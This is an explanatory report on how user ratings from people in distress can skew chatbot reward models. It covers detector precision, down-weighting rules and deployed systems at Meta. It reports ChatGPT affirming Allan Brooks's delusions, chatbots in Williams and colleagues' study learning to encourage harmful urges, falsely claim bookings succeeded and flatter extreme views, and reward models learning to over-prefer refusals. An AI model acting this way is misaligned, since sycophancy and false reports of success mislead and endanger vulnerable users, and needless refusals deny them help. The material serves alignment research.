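
### The Allan Brooks transcripts

For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analyzed more than a million words of transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

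OpenAI had developed these tools, a set of classifiers, with the MIT Media Lab and released them publicly in March 2025. According to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, Adler applied them to a sample of 200 messages. More than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90 percent affirmed his uniqueness. Futurism noted that OpenAI had not said whether it was using the classifiers itself.

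This shows why it helps to look at many messages together. A classifier that treated a single agreeing message as a sign of delusion would be useless, because such messages are normal, but agreement in nearly every message is much stronger evidence of delusion. However, Adler chose this case because it had gone badly wrong, and the reports give no comparable figures for a healthy, enthusiastic user of the same chatbot. If ChatGPT was agreeing with nearly everyone at the time, a high score would reflect ChatGPT's usual behavior more than Brooks's state of mind.

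The case also raises a problem of timing, because a user may rate a conversation in a different mental state from the one in which they wrote it. After Brooks realized what had happened, he complained to OpenAI, and one of the replies encouraged him to give a thumbs down to answers that were incorrect or otherwise problematic. If he had gone back and done so, he would have been rating conversations full of delusional material that he no longer believed. A distress classifier assesses the user's state at the time of writing, so a developer would at least need to record when the user gave each rating.

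### Why rare conditions produce so many false flags

In a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives from its system to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

How bad this gets depends on specificity, the share of conversations without the condition that the detector correctly leaves alone. Let *q* be the share of conversations that really show the condition, *r* the recall and *c* the specificity. Then

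precision = *qr* / [*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)]

Take 300,000 conversations, of which 1 in 300, or 1,000, show severe vulnerability. A detector with 90 percent recall flags 900 of them. If its specificity is 99 percent, it also flags 1 percent of the other 299,000, which is 2,990. Only 900 of its 3,890 flags are right, a precision of 23 percent. If its specificity is 99.9 percent, it makes only 299 false flags and precision rises to 75 percent. For rarer conditions, the same detector does much worse:

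| What the detector judges | Share with the condition | Precision at 99% specificity | Precision at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, for severe vulnerability | 1 in 300 | 23% | 75% |
| Users in a given week, for psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% | 39% |
| Single messages, for psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 1% | 8% |

For half the flags on single messages to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.991 percent.

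High scores in published tests can therefore be misleading. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a classifier for delusion-related language with a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 88 percent. Its makers built it from 3,000 Reddit posts, half of which they treated as delusion-related. The reported accuracy implies a specificity of about 98 percent. If only 1 in 10,000 texts contained such language, the same classifier would have a precision of less than half a percent.

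The 99 percent column understates the specificity of Sharma and colleagues' detector, at least for severe vulnerability. The detector graded only a third of a percent of all conversations severe, so even if every one of those grades were wrong, its specificity would be 99.7 percent.

For the same reason, the share of conversations the detector flagged, 1 in 300, may differ from the share of users who really were in crisis. If half the flags were wrong and the detector caught 90 percent of real cases, the true figure would be about 1 in 540. The detector's precision could be well above or well below 50 percent, and the published validation isn't enough to determine which.

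The harm from false flags also depends on what the developer does with them. A user shown a crisis banner by mistake can dismiss it and perhaps complain. Nobody notices when a rating counts for less, so the developer gets no complaints that would reveal the errors. At 99 percent specificity, false flags would affect only about 1 percent of all ratings. They would hardly matter if spread evenly, but they are likely to cluster in conversations about illness, grief, faith and fiction, where they could distort the reward.

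### Who gets flagged by mistake

Fiction is a clear source of detection errors. Moore and colleagues revised their detector many times to help it distinguish role-play from what users really meant. Sharma and colleagues' schemas for dependency and distorted beliefs exclude role-play, but their vulnerability schema does not. One group of conversations that Opus graded as moderately vulnerable consists of long role-plays about characters who harm themselves or have panic attacks.

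Ignoring all fiction would also miss real cases. Two users in that group disclosed real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma. One of Moore and colleagues' participants started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

Too blunt a definition of delusion can wrongly flag religious users. *The Dynamics of Delusion* counts any apparent belief in something physically impossible or highly implausible as delusional. It exempts jokes, stories, hypotheticals and figures of speech, but not faith. Taken literally, this definition includes a belief in miracles. Sharma and colleagues distinguish more carefully, treating religious guidance, astrology or tarot as healthy when people use it for reflection, and as a problem when the chatbot presents it as fact that overrides, for example, medical advice.

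Opus still has to distinguish between them using a few lines of text. In one of the schema's severe examples, a user says their dead mother sends instructions, and the chatbot urges the user to follow them in a financial decision. A widow who says her husband is still with her and would want her to sell the house may use very similar words.

Claims of scientific discovery are also hard to classify. In one group of conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude congratulated users on solving famous problems in mathematics and physics. Such claims can be a sign of mania, and Brooks's case shows how far a chatbot's encouragement can go. But as chatbots get better at mathematics, more of these claims will be true, and a schema that treats them as a warning sign will produce more false flags.

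Discounting a carer's rating may be wrong even when the detector is right about the carer's state. The schema's examples of moderate vulnerability include a parent whose eight-year-old has just been diagnosed with leukemia and someone worn out by looking after a mother with advanced Alzheimer's. Both are plainly in distress. But the parent wants to know what to ask the doctors, and nothing suggests that they can't tell a useful list of questions from a useless one. A thumbs up from them is probably good data. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because the category itself includes people who can judge an answer well.

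Some users are carers writing about someone else's symptoms. A woman who asks how to respond to her brother's belief that his food is poisoned may describe the delusion in as much detail as he would. A detector that analyzes the whole conversation has a good chance of distinguishing her from a user who has the delusion, but one that looks for delusional content in single messages may not.

### Who gets missed

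Morrin and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people in very different states may write much the same thing. They add that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while others whose thoughts are disorganized may pose no danger to anyone. A classifier that relies on how alarming the text looks will tend to miss the first group and flag the second.

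The screen can miss users who speak indirectly, and Moore and colleagues note that there are many euphemisms for suicide. Sharma and colleagues also had it discard conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so that a refusal to help would not count as a failure to empower the user. That was reasonable for their study, but one of Moore and colleagues' participants believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that he therefore had to kill its employees. A distress classifier with the same screen might discard a conversation like his before it reached the stronger model.

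Detectors may also make more errors for some groups of users than for others, but the main validation studies don't measure this. Sharma and colleagues tested their grades only on English conversations, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs in other languages. Both teams report errors by type of sign, but not by users' dialect, race or neurodivergence. Researchers often don't have this information about users. Only four of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants gave any demographic details.

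Detectors probably err more often for some users than for others. An autistic user who writes at length about one subject might look manic to a model that learned what is typical from other people. Slang or a literal translation can make a remark sound more or less desperate than it is. Sharma and colleagues' instruction not to treat typos and fragmented writing as distress suggests that they saw this risk, but they don't report whether the instruction worked.

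Even a small difference in specificity would matter, because a detector with a specificity of 99 percent for one group and 98 percent for another would wrongly flag members of the second group twice as often. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 2,300 conversations without the condition from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and Sharma and colleagues' test had 50 conversations in total.

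### Grading the chatbot instead of the user

Some of these problems shrink if the detector judges the chatbot's answers instead of the user's state of mind. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, proposes this as a way to monitor psychological risk. Its detector looks for eight behaviors, including claims to have emotions, appeals to the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and promises to agree with the user whatever happens. A simple statistical model picks out possible cases, and a language model then confirms or rejects them. On examples that a person had labeled, the two models together had an average precision of 86 percent and a recall of 76 percent.

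In ordinary conversations, the four versions the team tested flagged between 0.4 and 3.8 percent of answers. Even if every flag had been wrong, specificity would have been between about 96 and 99.6 percent. In conversations from users who had experienced delusions, an answer was about four to seven times as likely as usual to show a given behavior if the previous answer had shown it, which supports judging longer stretches of conversation.

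Precision still varied with the material. When the team checked flags by hand, about 97 percent were correct on a small set of answers from people who had experienced delusions, and about 76 percent were correct on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The Replika figure is uncertain because the sample was small. Role-play made flags hard to judge here too. Used alone, the language model flagged 27 percent of Replika's answers as claims to have a physical body. Most of these contained stage directions like those used in role-play, and the team could not tell how many were real claims.

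Akpinar and colleagues warn against using these flags to make judgments about specific users or conversations. A developer could still use them to mark down an answer in which the chatbot begs the user to stay, without deciding whether that user is lonely or dependent. But the eight behaviors do not include endorsing a delusion or praising a reckless plan, which matter most in psychosis and mania and are harder to judge from the answer alone. "Yes, go for it" may be good advice for someone who has planned a business for two years, but terrible advice for someone who thought of it at three that morning and now wants to put their savings into it.

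## Ways of discounting a rating and what each does to the reward

After a detector flags a conversation, the developer must decide how much weight to give its rating. A mild discount can leave the reward model still giving the same answer the highest score. Some rules that sound more careful than excluding the rating work less well.

### The weighted loss

A reward model trained on thumbs up and thumbs down learns by making a total penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. With weights, the loss is

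*L*(*θ*) = −Σ *wᵢ* [*yᵢ* log *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *pᵢ*)]

This is the penalty that Han and colleagues used for hearts, added up over all ratings, with a weight *wᵢ* that sets how much rating *i* counts. The label *yᵢ* is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of a thumbs up, and *θ* is the set of model parameters that training adjusts. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum for reward models that learn from pairs of answers.

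Let *zᵢ* be the probability of distress that the classifier gives the conversation. The table shows three ways to turn it into a weight, with the same hypothetical threshold of 0.8 and weight of 0.25 as before:

| Rule | Weight | If *z* = 0.7 | If *z* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0 at or above the threshold, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed discount | 0.25 at or above the threshold, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
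| Sliding weight | 1 − *z* | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The sliding weight avoids treating a conversation that scores 0.79 very differently from one that scores 0.81. But it slightly discounts everyone's ratings, since even an ordinary user's rating loses a tenth of its weight if the conversation scores 0.1. The scores also need to behave like probabilities. If only half of the conversations that score 0.9 show distress, the sliding weight discounts their ratings far too heavily.

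To see what a weight does to the reward, take a group of ratings that the reward model cannot tell apart, such as ratings of similar answers to similar prompts. The loss for this group is smallest when the model predicts the weighted share of approvals:

*p* = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

So a weight changes the reward by changing the mix of raters. If every rating in the group has the same weight, the weight cancels out. Suppose nearly all the people who tell a chatbot about coded messages from the television are distressed, and the detector flags them all. Giving their ratings half or a tenth of the usual weight would barely change the predicted approval for those conversations. In a real reward model, ratings on one prompt also affect predictions for others, so the discount would have some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the cut in weight.

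The same problem arises if the reward model can detect distress. It will then predict one approval rate for distressed users and another for everyone else, and down-weighting will barely change either. Down-weighting works best when the classifier has information that the reward model lacks. For example, a distress classifier could read the whole conversation, while Meta's heart model read at most ten turns.

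### An invented example

Imagine a kind of prompt on which 40 percent of ratings come from distressed users. A user describes a bold plan, say, and the chatbot can give either a validating answer or a grounding one. The reward model can't tell the two groups of users apart, and both answers get the same mix of raters. They approve at these rates:

| | Validating answer | Grounding answer |
|---|---|---|
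| Ordinary users | 60% | 70% |
| Distressed users | 90% | 30% |

All of these numbers are invented, because nobody has published real ones.

If all ratings count in full, the validating answer gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72 percent approval and the grounding answer gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 percent. The reward model therefore scores the validating answer higher, although most raters are ordinary users, who prefer the grounding answer.

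*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of mixing these ratings. If a fraction *f* of ratings comes from people whose state moves their approval by *δ*, the pooled approval moves by *fδ*. The paper is about paid raters working under strain and presents a hypothesis without data, but the same arithmetic applies here. The shift is +12 points for the validating answer and −16 for the grounding one. Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce this shift.

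Suppose the developer has a detector that flags 80 percent of the distressed users and no one else. The last row of the table assumes a different detector, which assigns an average probability of distress of 0.8 to distressed users and 0.1 to ordinary users.

| Rule | Validating answer | Grounding answer | Favored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 72.0% | 54.0% | Validating |
| Half weight | 68.6% | 58.6% | Validating |
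| Quarter weight | 66.3% | 61.6% | Validating |
| Exclusion | 63.5% | 65.3% | Grounding |
| Sliding weight | 63.9% | 64.8% | Grounding |

Excluding the flagged ratings leaves grounding only 1.8 points ahead of validation. The detector misses a fifth of distressed users, who still give about 12 percent of the remaining ratings and prefer validation much more strongly than ordinary users prefer grounding. The gap is small enough that the reward model's ordinary prediction errors could hide it.

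Giving distressed users' ratings half weight narrows the gap between the answers from 18 points to 10 but doesn't change which one scores higher. That changes only when the weight falls below about 0.06. In this example, a developer who down-weighted the ratings to keep some of these users' feedback would have to give up nearly all of it to change the result.

### How good the detector has to be

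The example depends on a few quantities, so it is easy to see when the result changes. Let *s* be the share of ratings that come from distressed users, *r* the detector's recall and *w* the weight of a flagged rating. *D* is the distressed users' preference for the validating answer, here 60 points, and *O* is the ordinary users' preference for the grounding answer, here 10 points. Without false flags, the grounding answer wins if

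*s*[1 − *r*(1 − *w*)] × *D* < (1 − *s*) × *O*

The left side is the push toward validation that remains after the discount, and the right side is the push toward grounding. With the numbers above, this becomes *r*(1 − *w*) > 0.75. Even exclusion (*w* = 0) therefore works only if recall is above 75 percent. At 70 percent recall, the validating answer again scores higher, 65.0 to 63.3, and at 60 percent it leads by more, 66.3 to 61.6.

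The detector that Sharma and colleagues built might manage a recall of about 80 percent. That leaves little room for error, and the requirement gets stricter as the share of distressed raters grows:

| Share of ratings from distressed users | Recall needed with exclusion | Highest weight that works at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Any |
| 20% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 40% | 75% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 89% | No weight works |
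| 80% | 96% | No weight works |

When distressed users make up less than about 14 percent of users, ordinary users' ratings outweigh theirs without discounting. Discounting therefore helps most when the share of distressed users is in a middle range. Where they dominate a kind of conversation, there is the most to correct, but the few the detector misses are enough to outvote everyone else.

False flags make this worse, though the effect grows slowly if they fall on ordinary users at random. At 80 percent recall, the detector would have to exclude a fifth of the ordinary users on this kind of prompt before the two answers tied. The false-flag rate across all conversations is probably far lower, but false flags cluster in certain subjects. They would also do more damage if they fell mostly on ordinary users who liked the grounding answer, perhaps because those users wrote more about their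 worries.

### Changing the label instead of the weight

A developer can also keep a flagged rating at full weight but make its label less definite, for example by replacing both 1 and 0 with 0.5. Flagged ratings then pull the prediction for either answer toward 0.5. At 80 percent recall, the validating answer scores 59.2 percent and the grounding answer 60.4 percent, a slightly smaller lead for the grounding answer than under exclusion. The two methods differ more when the detector flags every conversation of a certain kind, because exclusion leaves the reward model with no examples of that kind, while neutral labels train it to score the two answers equally.

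In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) softened the labels on suspect data without any information about the raters. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public data set of paired answers and averaged the models' scores. In about a quarter of the pairs, the answer that the human had rejected scored higher on average. In a separate set of the 500 pairs where the models disagreed most with the human label, GPT-4 agreed with that label only 16 percent of the time. Softening or reversing such labels improved the reward model.

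Reversing labels would be reckless here, even though the results look excellent in the invented example, with 66.8 percent for the grounding answer and 46.4 percent for the validating one. It assumes that a distressed user is wrong about everything. If someone in a crisis gave a thumbs up to an answer that helped them phone a friend, the reversed label would train the reward model to score that answer lower.

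Other methods give each rating or rater a reliability score. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) estimate a score from 0 to 1 for each comparison between two answers. A score of 1 means the label is trustworthy, 0.5 means it carries no information, and 0 means it is reversed. The method lowers the score when the model being trained strongly contradicts the label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

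Methods like these need most of the data to be sound. Luo and colleagues prove that theirs finds the wrong labels under certain conditions, including that the first round of training already points in the right direction. The invented example doesn't meet that condition, because a model trained on all the ratings would start out favoring validation. It might then classify the ordinary users who preferred grounding as unreliable.

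Luo and colleagues also show that a single label is weak evidence of whether it has been reversed. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 70 percent of the time, and a label has an even chance of being reversed. Even the best possible test for reversal from that label alone will be wrong 30 percent of the time. A developer deciding whether to trust one manic user's thumbs up therefore needs evidence beyond the rating, such as the conversation or a clinician's view of the answer.

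### Discounting only some of a distressed user's ratings

Some narrower rules sound fairer than excluding every rating from a flagged conversation. One would discount approvals but keep complaints, because an unhappy user in a crisis may be reporting a real failure. Another would discount a rating only if the answer is validating, so a manic user's thumbs up for advice to sleep would still count. This rule needs a second classifier to judge the answer. The table applies both rules to the invented example, again with 80 percent recall and a weight of 0, and assumes that the answer classifier makes no mistakes.

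| Flagged ratings that the developer excludes | Validating answer | Grounding answer | Favored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.5% | 65.3% | Grounding |
| All approvals | 60.7% | 49.1% | Validating |
| All ratings of validating answers | 63.5% | 54.0% | Validating |
| Approvals of validating answers | 60.7% | 54.0% | Validating |
| Approvals of validating answers and complaints about grounding answers | 60.7% | 69.6% | Grounding |

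Discounting approvals but keeping complaints is a bad rule here. It lowers the validating answer's score, but it also lowers the grounding answer's score, because it removes distressed users' few approvals of grounding and keeps their many complaints about it. The validating answer would still score higher even if the detector caught every distressed user.

The rules that target only validating answers fail for a similar reason, even with a perfect detector. They would work if distressed users loved validation but weren't hostile to grounding answers. If those users approved of the grounding answer 60 percent of the time instead of 30, it would score 66 percent, and excluding only the flagged ratings of validating answers would be enough to put it ahead of the validating answer. So a developer would need to know how people in a manic or delusional state rate a kind, well-written grounding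 answer, and no published study seems to have measured this.

The rule in the last row works best because it removes only ratings that favor validation. Its flaw is that the developer has already decided which answer should score higher and keeps only the distressed users' ratings that agree. For delusions that may be the right decision, but the ratings then add little, and rewarding grounding answers directly would be simpler.

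Judging the answer instead of the user has the advantage of also covering people who are not distressed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example from real chat logs in which a user responded positively after getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. A distress classifier isn't designed to flag that user, but a check on the answer could catch the violation.

### Capping each user's influence

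Capping the total weight of each user's ratings doesn't require judging anyone's mental state. If a user has left *n* ratings and the cap is *m*, each of their ratings gets a weight of *m*/*n* when *n* is larger than *m*, and 1 otherwise, so no user counts for more than *m* ratings in total.

A cap on each user's ratings could work well for dependency if people who use a chatbot all day also rate it more often. If each distressed user in the example rates five times as often as an ordinary user, distressed users leave 40 percent of the ratings but are only about 12 percent of the people who rate. With the cap set at an ordinary user's number of ratings, the validating answer gets 63.5 percent and the grounding answer 65.3 percent, the same as with exclusion at 80 percent recall. But if distressed users rate no more often than anyone else, the cap doesn't help.

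There is some evidence that a wider range of raters improves a reward model. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on users' reactions in real chat logs. Among data sets of the same size, those with ten times as many users consistently produced better models. The study measured general quality and did not test a cap or examine mental health.

A cap also requires the developer to know which ratings come from the same person. Anthropic unlinks rated conversations from the user's ID, so it would have to calculate each rating's weight before unlinking them.

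### Asking again later

The most respectful rule may be to ask the user again. A person who gave a thumbs up during a manic episode could see the same answer a month later and confirm or change the rating, so the developer would not have to guess what the person would think once well.

In the invented example, if distressed users had recovered by the time they were asked again and then rated as ordinary users do, about 64 percent of them would have to reply for the grounding answer to win. That is a lot to expect from an optional request, given that Meta's users gave a heart to one message in a thousand. The developer could instead leave flagged ratings out of training until the user confirmed them. This would exclude the flagged ratings of everyone who didn't reply, so it would depend on the detector just as exclusion does.

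People also change their ratings for no particular reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined pairs of scores that the same annotator gave to the same or a very similar exchange on a 100-point scale. In one data set, the scores in a fifth of these pairs differed by 15 points or more. One annotator scored an exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A changed rating is therefore weak evidence that someone was unwell the first time, and a developer would need to know how often ordinary users change theirs.

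An unchanged rating doesn't settle the matter either, because a user who is still deluded or dependent will probably give the same one again.

In the same work, annotators who were more consistent than most also judged content to be more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. It isn't known whether removing them leads to better reward models. The filter was meant to remove noise, but it also changed the standard of harm. Any filter on raters could have a similar effect, including one for distress if distressed users differ from others in what they want as well as in how well they judge.

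### Learning the weights from trusted examples

A developer could choose the result it wants and let an algorithm find weights that produce it, instead of choosing the weights by hand. Driss and colleagues do this by training a reward model on a large, messy data set and measuring how well it does on a small, trusted one. They calculate how that performance would change if each training example counted slightly more or less, adjust the weights, and repeat. To weight new data, they also train a simple formula that predicts an example's weight from its content.

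They tested this on about 155,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. When the trusted set consisted of mathematics, science and coding questions, the learned weights reduced the loss on unseen questions of that kind by 15 percent compared with equal weights. The learned weights also did better than every method the team tried that keeps only the most useful examples.

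For distressed users, the trusted set could be conversations in which clinicians had marked the better answer, much as Tahseen proposes. The algorithm would give a rating more weight if it helped the reward model agree with the clinicians. Two ratings from the same manic user could then get different weights, and nobody would have to diagnose the user.

This seems the most promising way to set weights, but it is untested for this purpose. The trusted sets in Driss and colleagues' experiments held 3,000 and 6,796 examples, and getting that many clinical judgments would be expensive. Clinicians also sometimes disagree, so the trusted examples would contain errors too. The formula might also give less weight to a subject or style of writing that happens to go with bad ratings, and the developer might not notice.

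### How deployed systems limit user ratings

Meta has published the most detail about training chatbots on real users' reactions. Both systems it describes limit the effect of every user's approval without assessing the user's mental state.

Han and colleagues gave the heart reward a small weight next to helpfulness and safety. Suppose a developer adds up an answer's three weighted scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented example, the validating answer leads by 18 points on user approval, which is worth 1.8 points at the 0.1 weight. The grounding answer can offset that with a 2.6-point lead on helpfulness, which has a weight of 0.7. At the 0.3 weight, it needs a 7.7-point lead. If the expert annotators behind the helpfulness score like grounding answers even slightly better, the small weight does more than halving the weight of flagged ratings, and it needs no classifier.

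The protection in Meta's own system was less direct. Han and colleagues trained the chatbot on the three rewards as separate tasks, each with its own prompts. The safety reward scored answers to prompts written to provoke harmful behavior, and the heart reward scored answers to prompts from real users. Only the heart reward would therefore score a warm, validating answer to a real user's grand plan, and the chatbot would have to learn any restraint from the other tasks. For future work, the team suggests a stricter design that counts the heart reward only for answers that also score high on helpfulness.

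Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a second Meta system, for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs up, with the same loss as above and equal weights. They concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct use as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could exploit their biases:

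- Users often skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favors long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the type of conversation, so the model can predict ratings from the subject without judging the answer.
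- The model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The last bias could matter a great deal for mania. If a user has been elated for fifty messages, such a model may predict a thumbs up for almost any answer. This would raise the scores of grounding and validating answers alike, so it would not by itself favor validation, but it would make the scores less informative where the choice of answer matters most.

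Nie and colleagues still used the thumbs-up model, but only to help rank candidate answers. The best of several answers becomes a training example if its score is high enough, and the main score comes from a model trained on annotators' preferences. User approval can therefore influence which of the existing answers the chatbot learns from, but the chatbot isn't trained for thousands of steps to produce answers that the thumbs-up model scores highly.

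The team also limits any one character to 3 percent of the conversations it selects for training, so that a few popular characters don't dominate. This works like a cap on users, except that one very active user could still supply a large share of the conversations by talking to many characters.

These limits protect the product more than the user. Nie and colleagues were trying to increase engagement, and the other user signal they kept for ranking was whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes, which a dependent user will nearly always do. A developer that carefully discounted distressed users' thumbs ratings but kept a signal like this would restore much of the influence it had removed.

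Peng and colleagues come closest to correcting bad ratings from users who complained when the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. They used a language model to infer users' satisfaction from their next message, which gave them about 186,000 examples. A language model then reread the complaints, checked whether the chatbot had refused and whether the request was harmful, and corrected the rating if the refusal was justified.

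The correction changed only 572 ratings, about 0.3 percent of the data, but it raised accuracy on sensitive prompts, where the reward model should score a refusal higher, from 28.5 percent to 90.4 percent. A small number of ratings can evidently determine what a reward model learns about a narrow kind of conversation, which supports the idea that ratings from distressed users could matter even though these users are few. The correction also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts, where the model should score a helpful answer higher, from 97 percent to 72 percent. The model had apparently learned to score refusals too highly.

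A distress rule could overshoot in the same way and train a reward model to prefer caution whenever someone sounds excited or sad. Peng and colleagues' rule could also go wrong for people in crisis, because its instructions list self-harm among the harmful subjects for which a refusal is correct. If a suicidal user asked for help, got a flat refusal and complained, the rule could treat the complaint as a mistake and train the reward model to favor the refusal.

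## What the model learns once the discounted ratings are gone

After a developer excludes ratings from people in crisis, the reward model still scores answers to them, but it does so by extrapolating from what calmer users liked. This is the coverage problem, in which the developer uses the reward in some situations that the ratings no longer cover.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes reward error to how poorly the reward model fits its ratings and how much the rated conversations differ from those the trained chatbot later has. Excluding distressed users' ratings may improve the fit, because the remaining ratings are more consistent, but it increases the difference between the two sets of conversations.

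An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss the damage. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model can do well on held-out ratings overall and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts. Suppose crisis conversations make up 0.3 percent of the test, and the reward model picks the better of two answers only half the time in those conversations, no better than chance, but 90 percent of the time elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is still 89.9 percent.

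A reward model can be inaccurate on answers outside the range of its training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a reward model agreed with a reference model on only 58 to 62 percent of comparisons that involved such answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that prompts unlike the reward model's own data often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse, so the team left them out. A developer who excludes flagged ratings could likewise keep prompts unlike the remaining data out of training on user approval, and train on them with rewards based on experts' judgments instead.

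### When calmer users' preferences carry over

Extending calmer users' preferences to everyone will often work, because people in every state of mind tend to want a clear answer that addresses what they wrote. If calmer users also like answers that gently question a doubtful claim, the reward model may favor the same approach with someone who is manic.

Counseling data give some idea of how well reward models trained on general preferences can judge counseling answers. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers to people seeking counseling. Three leading general-purpose models picked the better answer 58, 69 and 87 percent of the time. The team also trained two smaller models on general preference data alone, and both scored about 82 percent. Adding some 34,000 counseling comparisons to the training data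 raised that to about 97 percent.

The gain probably overstates what the models learned about counseling. GPT-4o chose the better answer in both the training and the test pairs, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. Two therapists who checked 200 pairs agreed with its choices 92 and 85 percent of the time. Only 529 of the 26,483 messages from people seeking help were in the crisis and safety category, so the results mostly concern milder problems.

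Whether calmer users' preferences are worth extending also depends on who those users are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people chose the more validating of two answers than the less validating one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a crowdworker data set, 8.6 points among visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a data set with annotators from five countries. For moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

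A developer whose remaining raters resemble the Chatbot Arena voters would therefore still teach the reward model to favor validation where it is least appropriate. Even sensible raters could teach it this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that people often prefer a response that agrees with the user because the user is right, and a model trained on those choices may learn to link agreement with reward more generally. The reward model could then favor agreeing with a user who has a delusion, even though no deluded user had rated anything.

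One proposal is to check whether users' claims in the data are valid and rebalance the data where agreeing with them is wrong. This would keep distressed users' ratings when their claims are sound.

### When a thumbs down was the useful part

Discounting these ratings loses the most information when distressed users know something that calmer users don't. A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts and gets a flat refusal, or only a hotline number, can tell that the answer didn't help, while a calmer reader may think it looks responsible.

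The example below uses invented numbers and again assumes that distressed users leave 40 percent of the ratings on this kind of prompt. Both answers give the hotline number, but the fuller one also responds to what the person said and suggests someone to call tonight.

| | Hotline number only | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from calmer users | 65% | 60% |
| Approval from distressed users | 15% | 75% |
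| Predicted approval with all ratings | 45.0% | 66.0% |
| After excluding 80% of distressed users' ratings | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| After excluding all of them | 65.0% | 60.0% |

With every rating included, the fuller answer leads by 21 points. Its lead disappears once the detector catches more than seven in eight distressed users. Better detection therefore leads to worse answers here, whereas it helped in the earlier example, where distressed users preferred validation. The same rule could improve answers to manic users and worsen answers to suicidal ones, which is a reason to discount by condition instead of by one broad category of distress.

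Unhelpful answers of this kind are common. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. The median model met 94.5 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46 percent of those for calming the situation. One model, as served to users, returned nothing in 34 percent of conversations with an escalating pattern, compared with 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide. If that happened in a live product, a sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings from agitated users might be the quickest sign of the fault, and a distress classifier would probably flag many of those conversations.

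### Williams and colleagues' simulated users

The fullest experiment on training with ratings from susceptible users is from 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. They built four settings with about 128,000 opening situations:

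| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A wish to drink, gamble, steal or act on another harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket or table, which always fails because of an error the user can't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | To leave out the risks and nudge the user toward it |
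| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

A language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes answers like the good examples more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely, without a separate reward model. The updated chatbot held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

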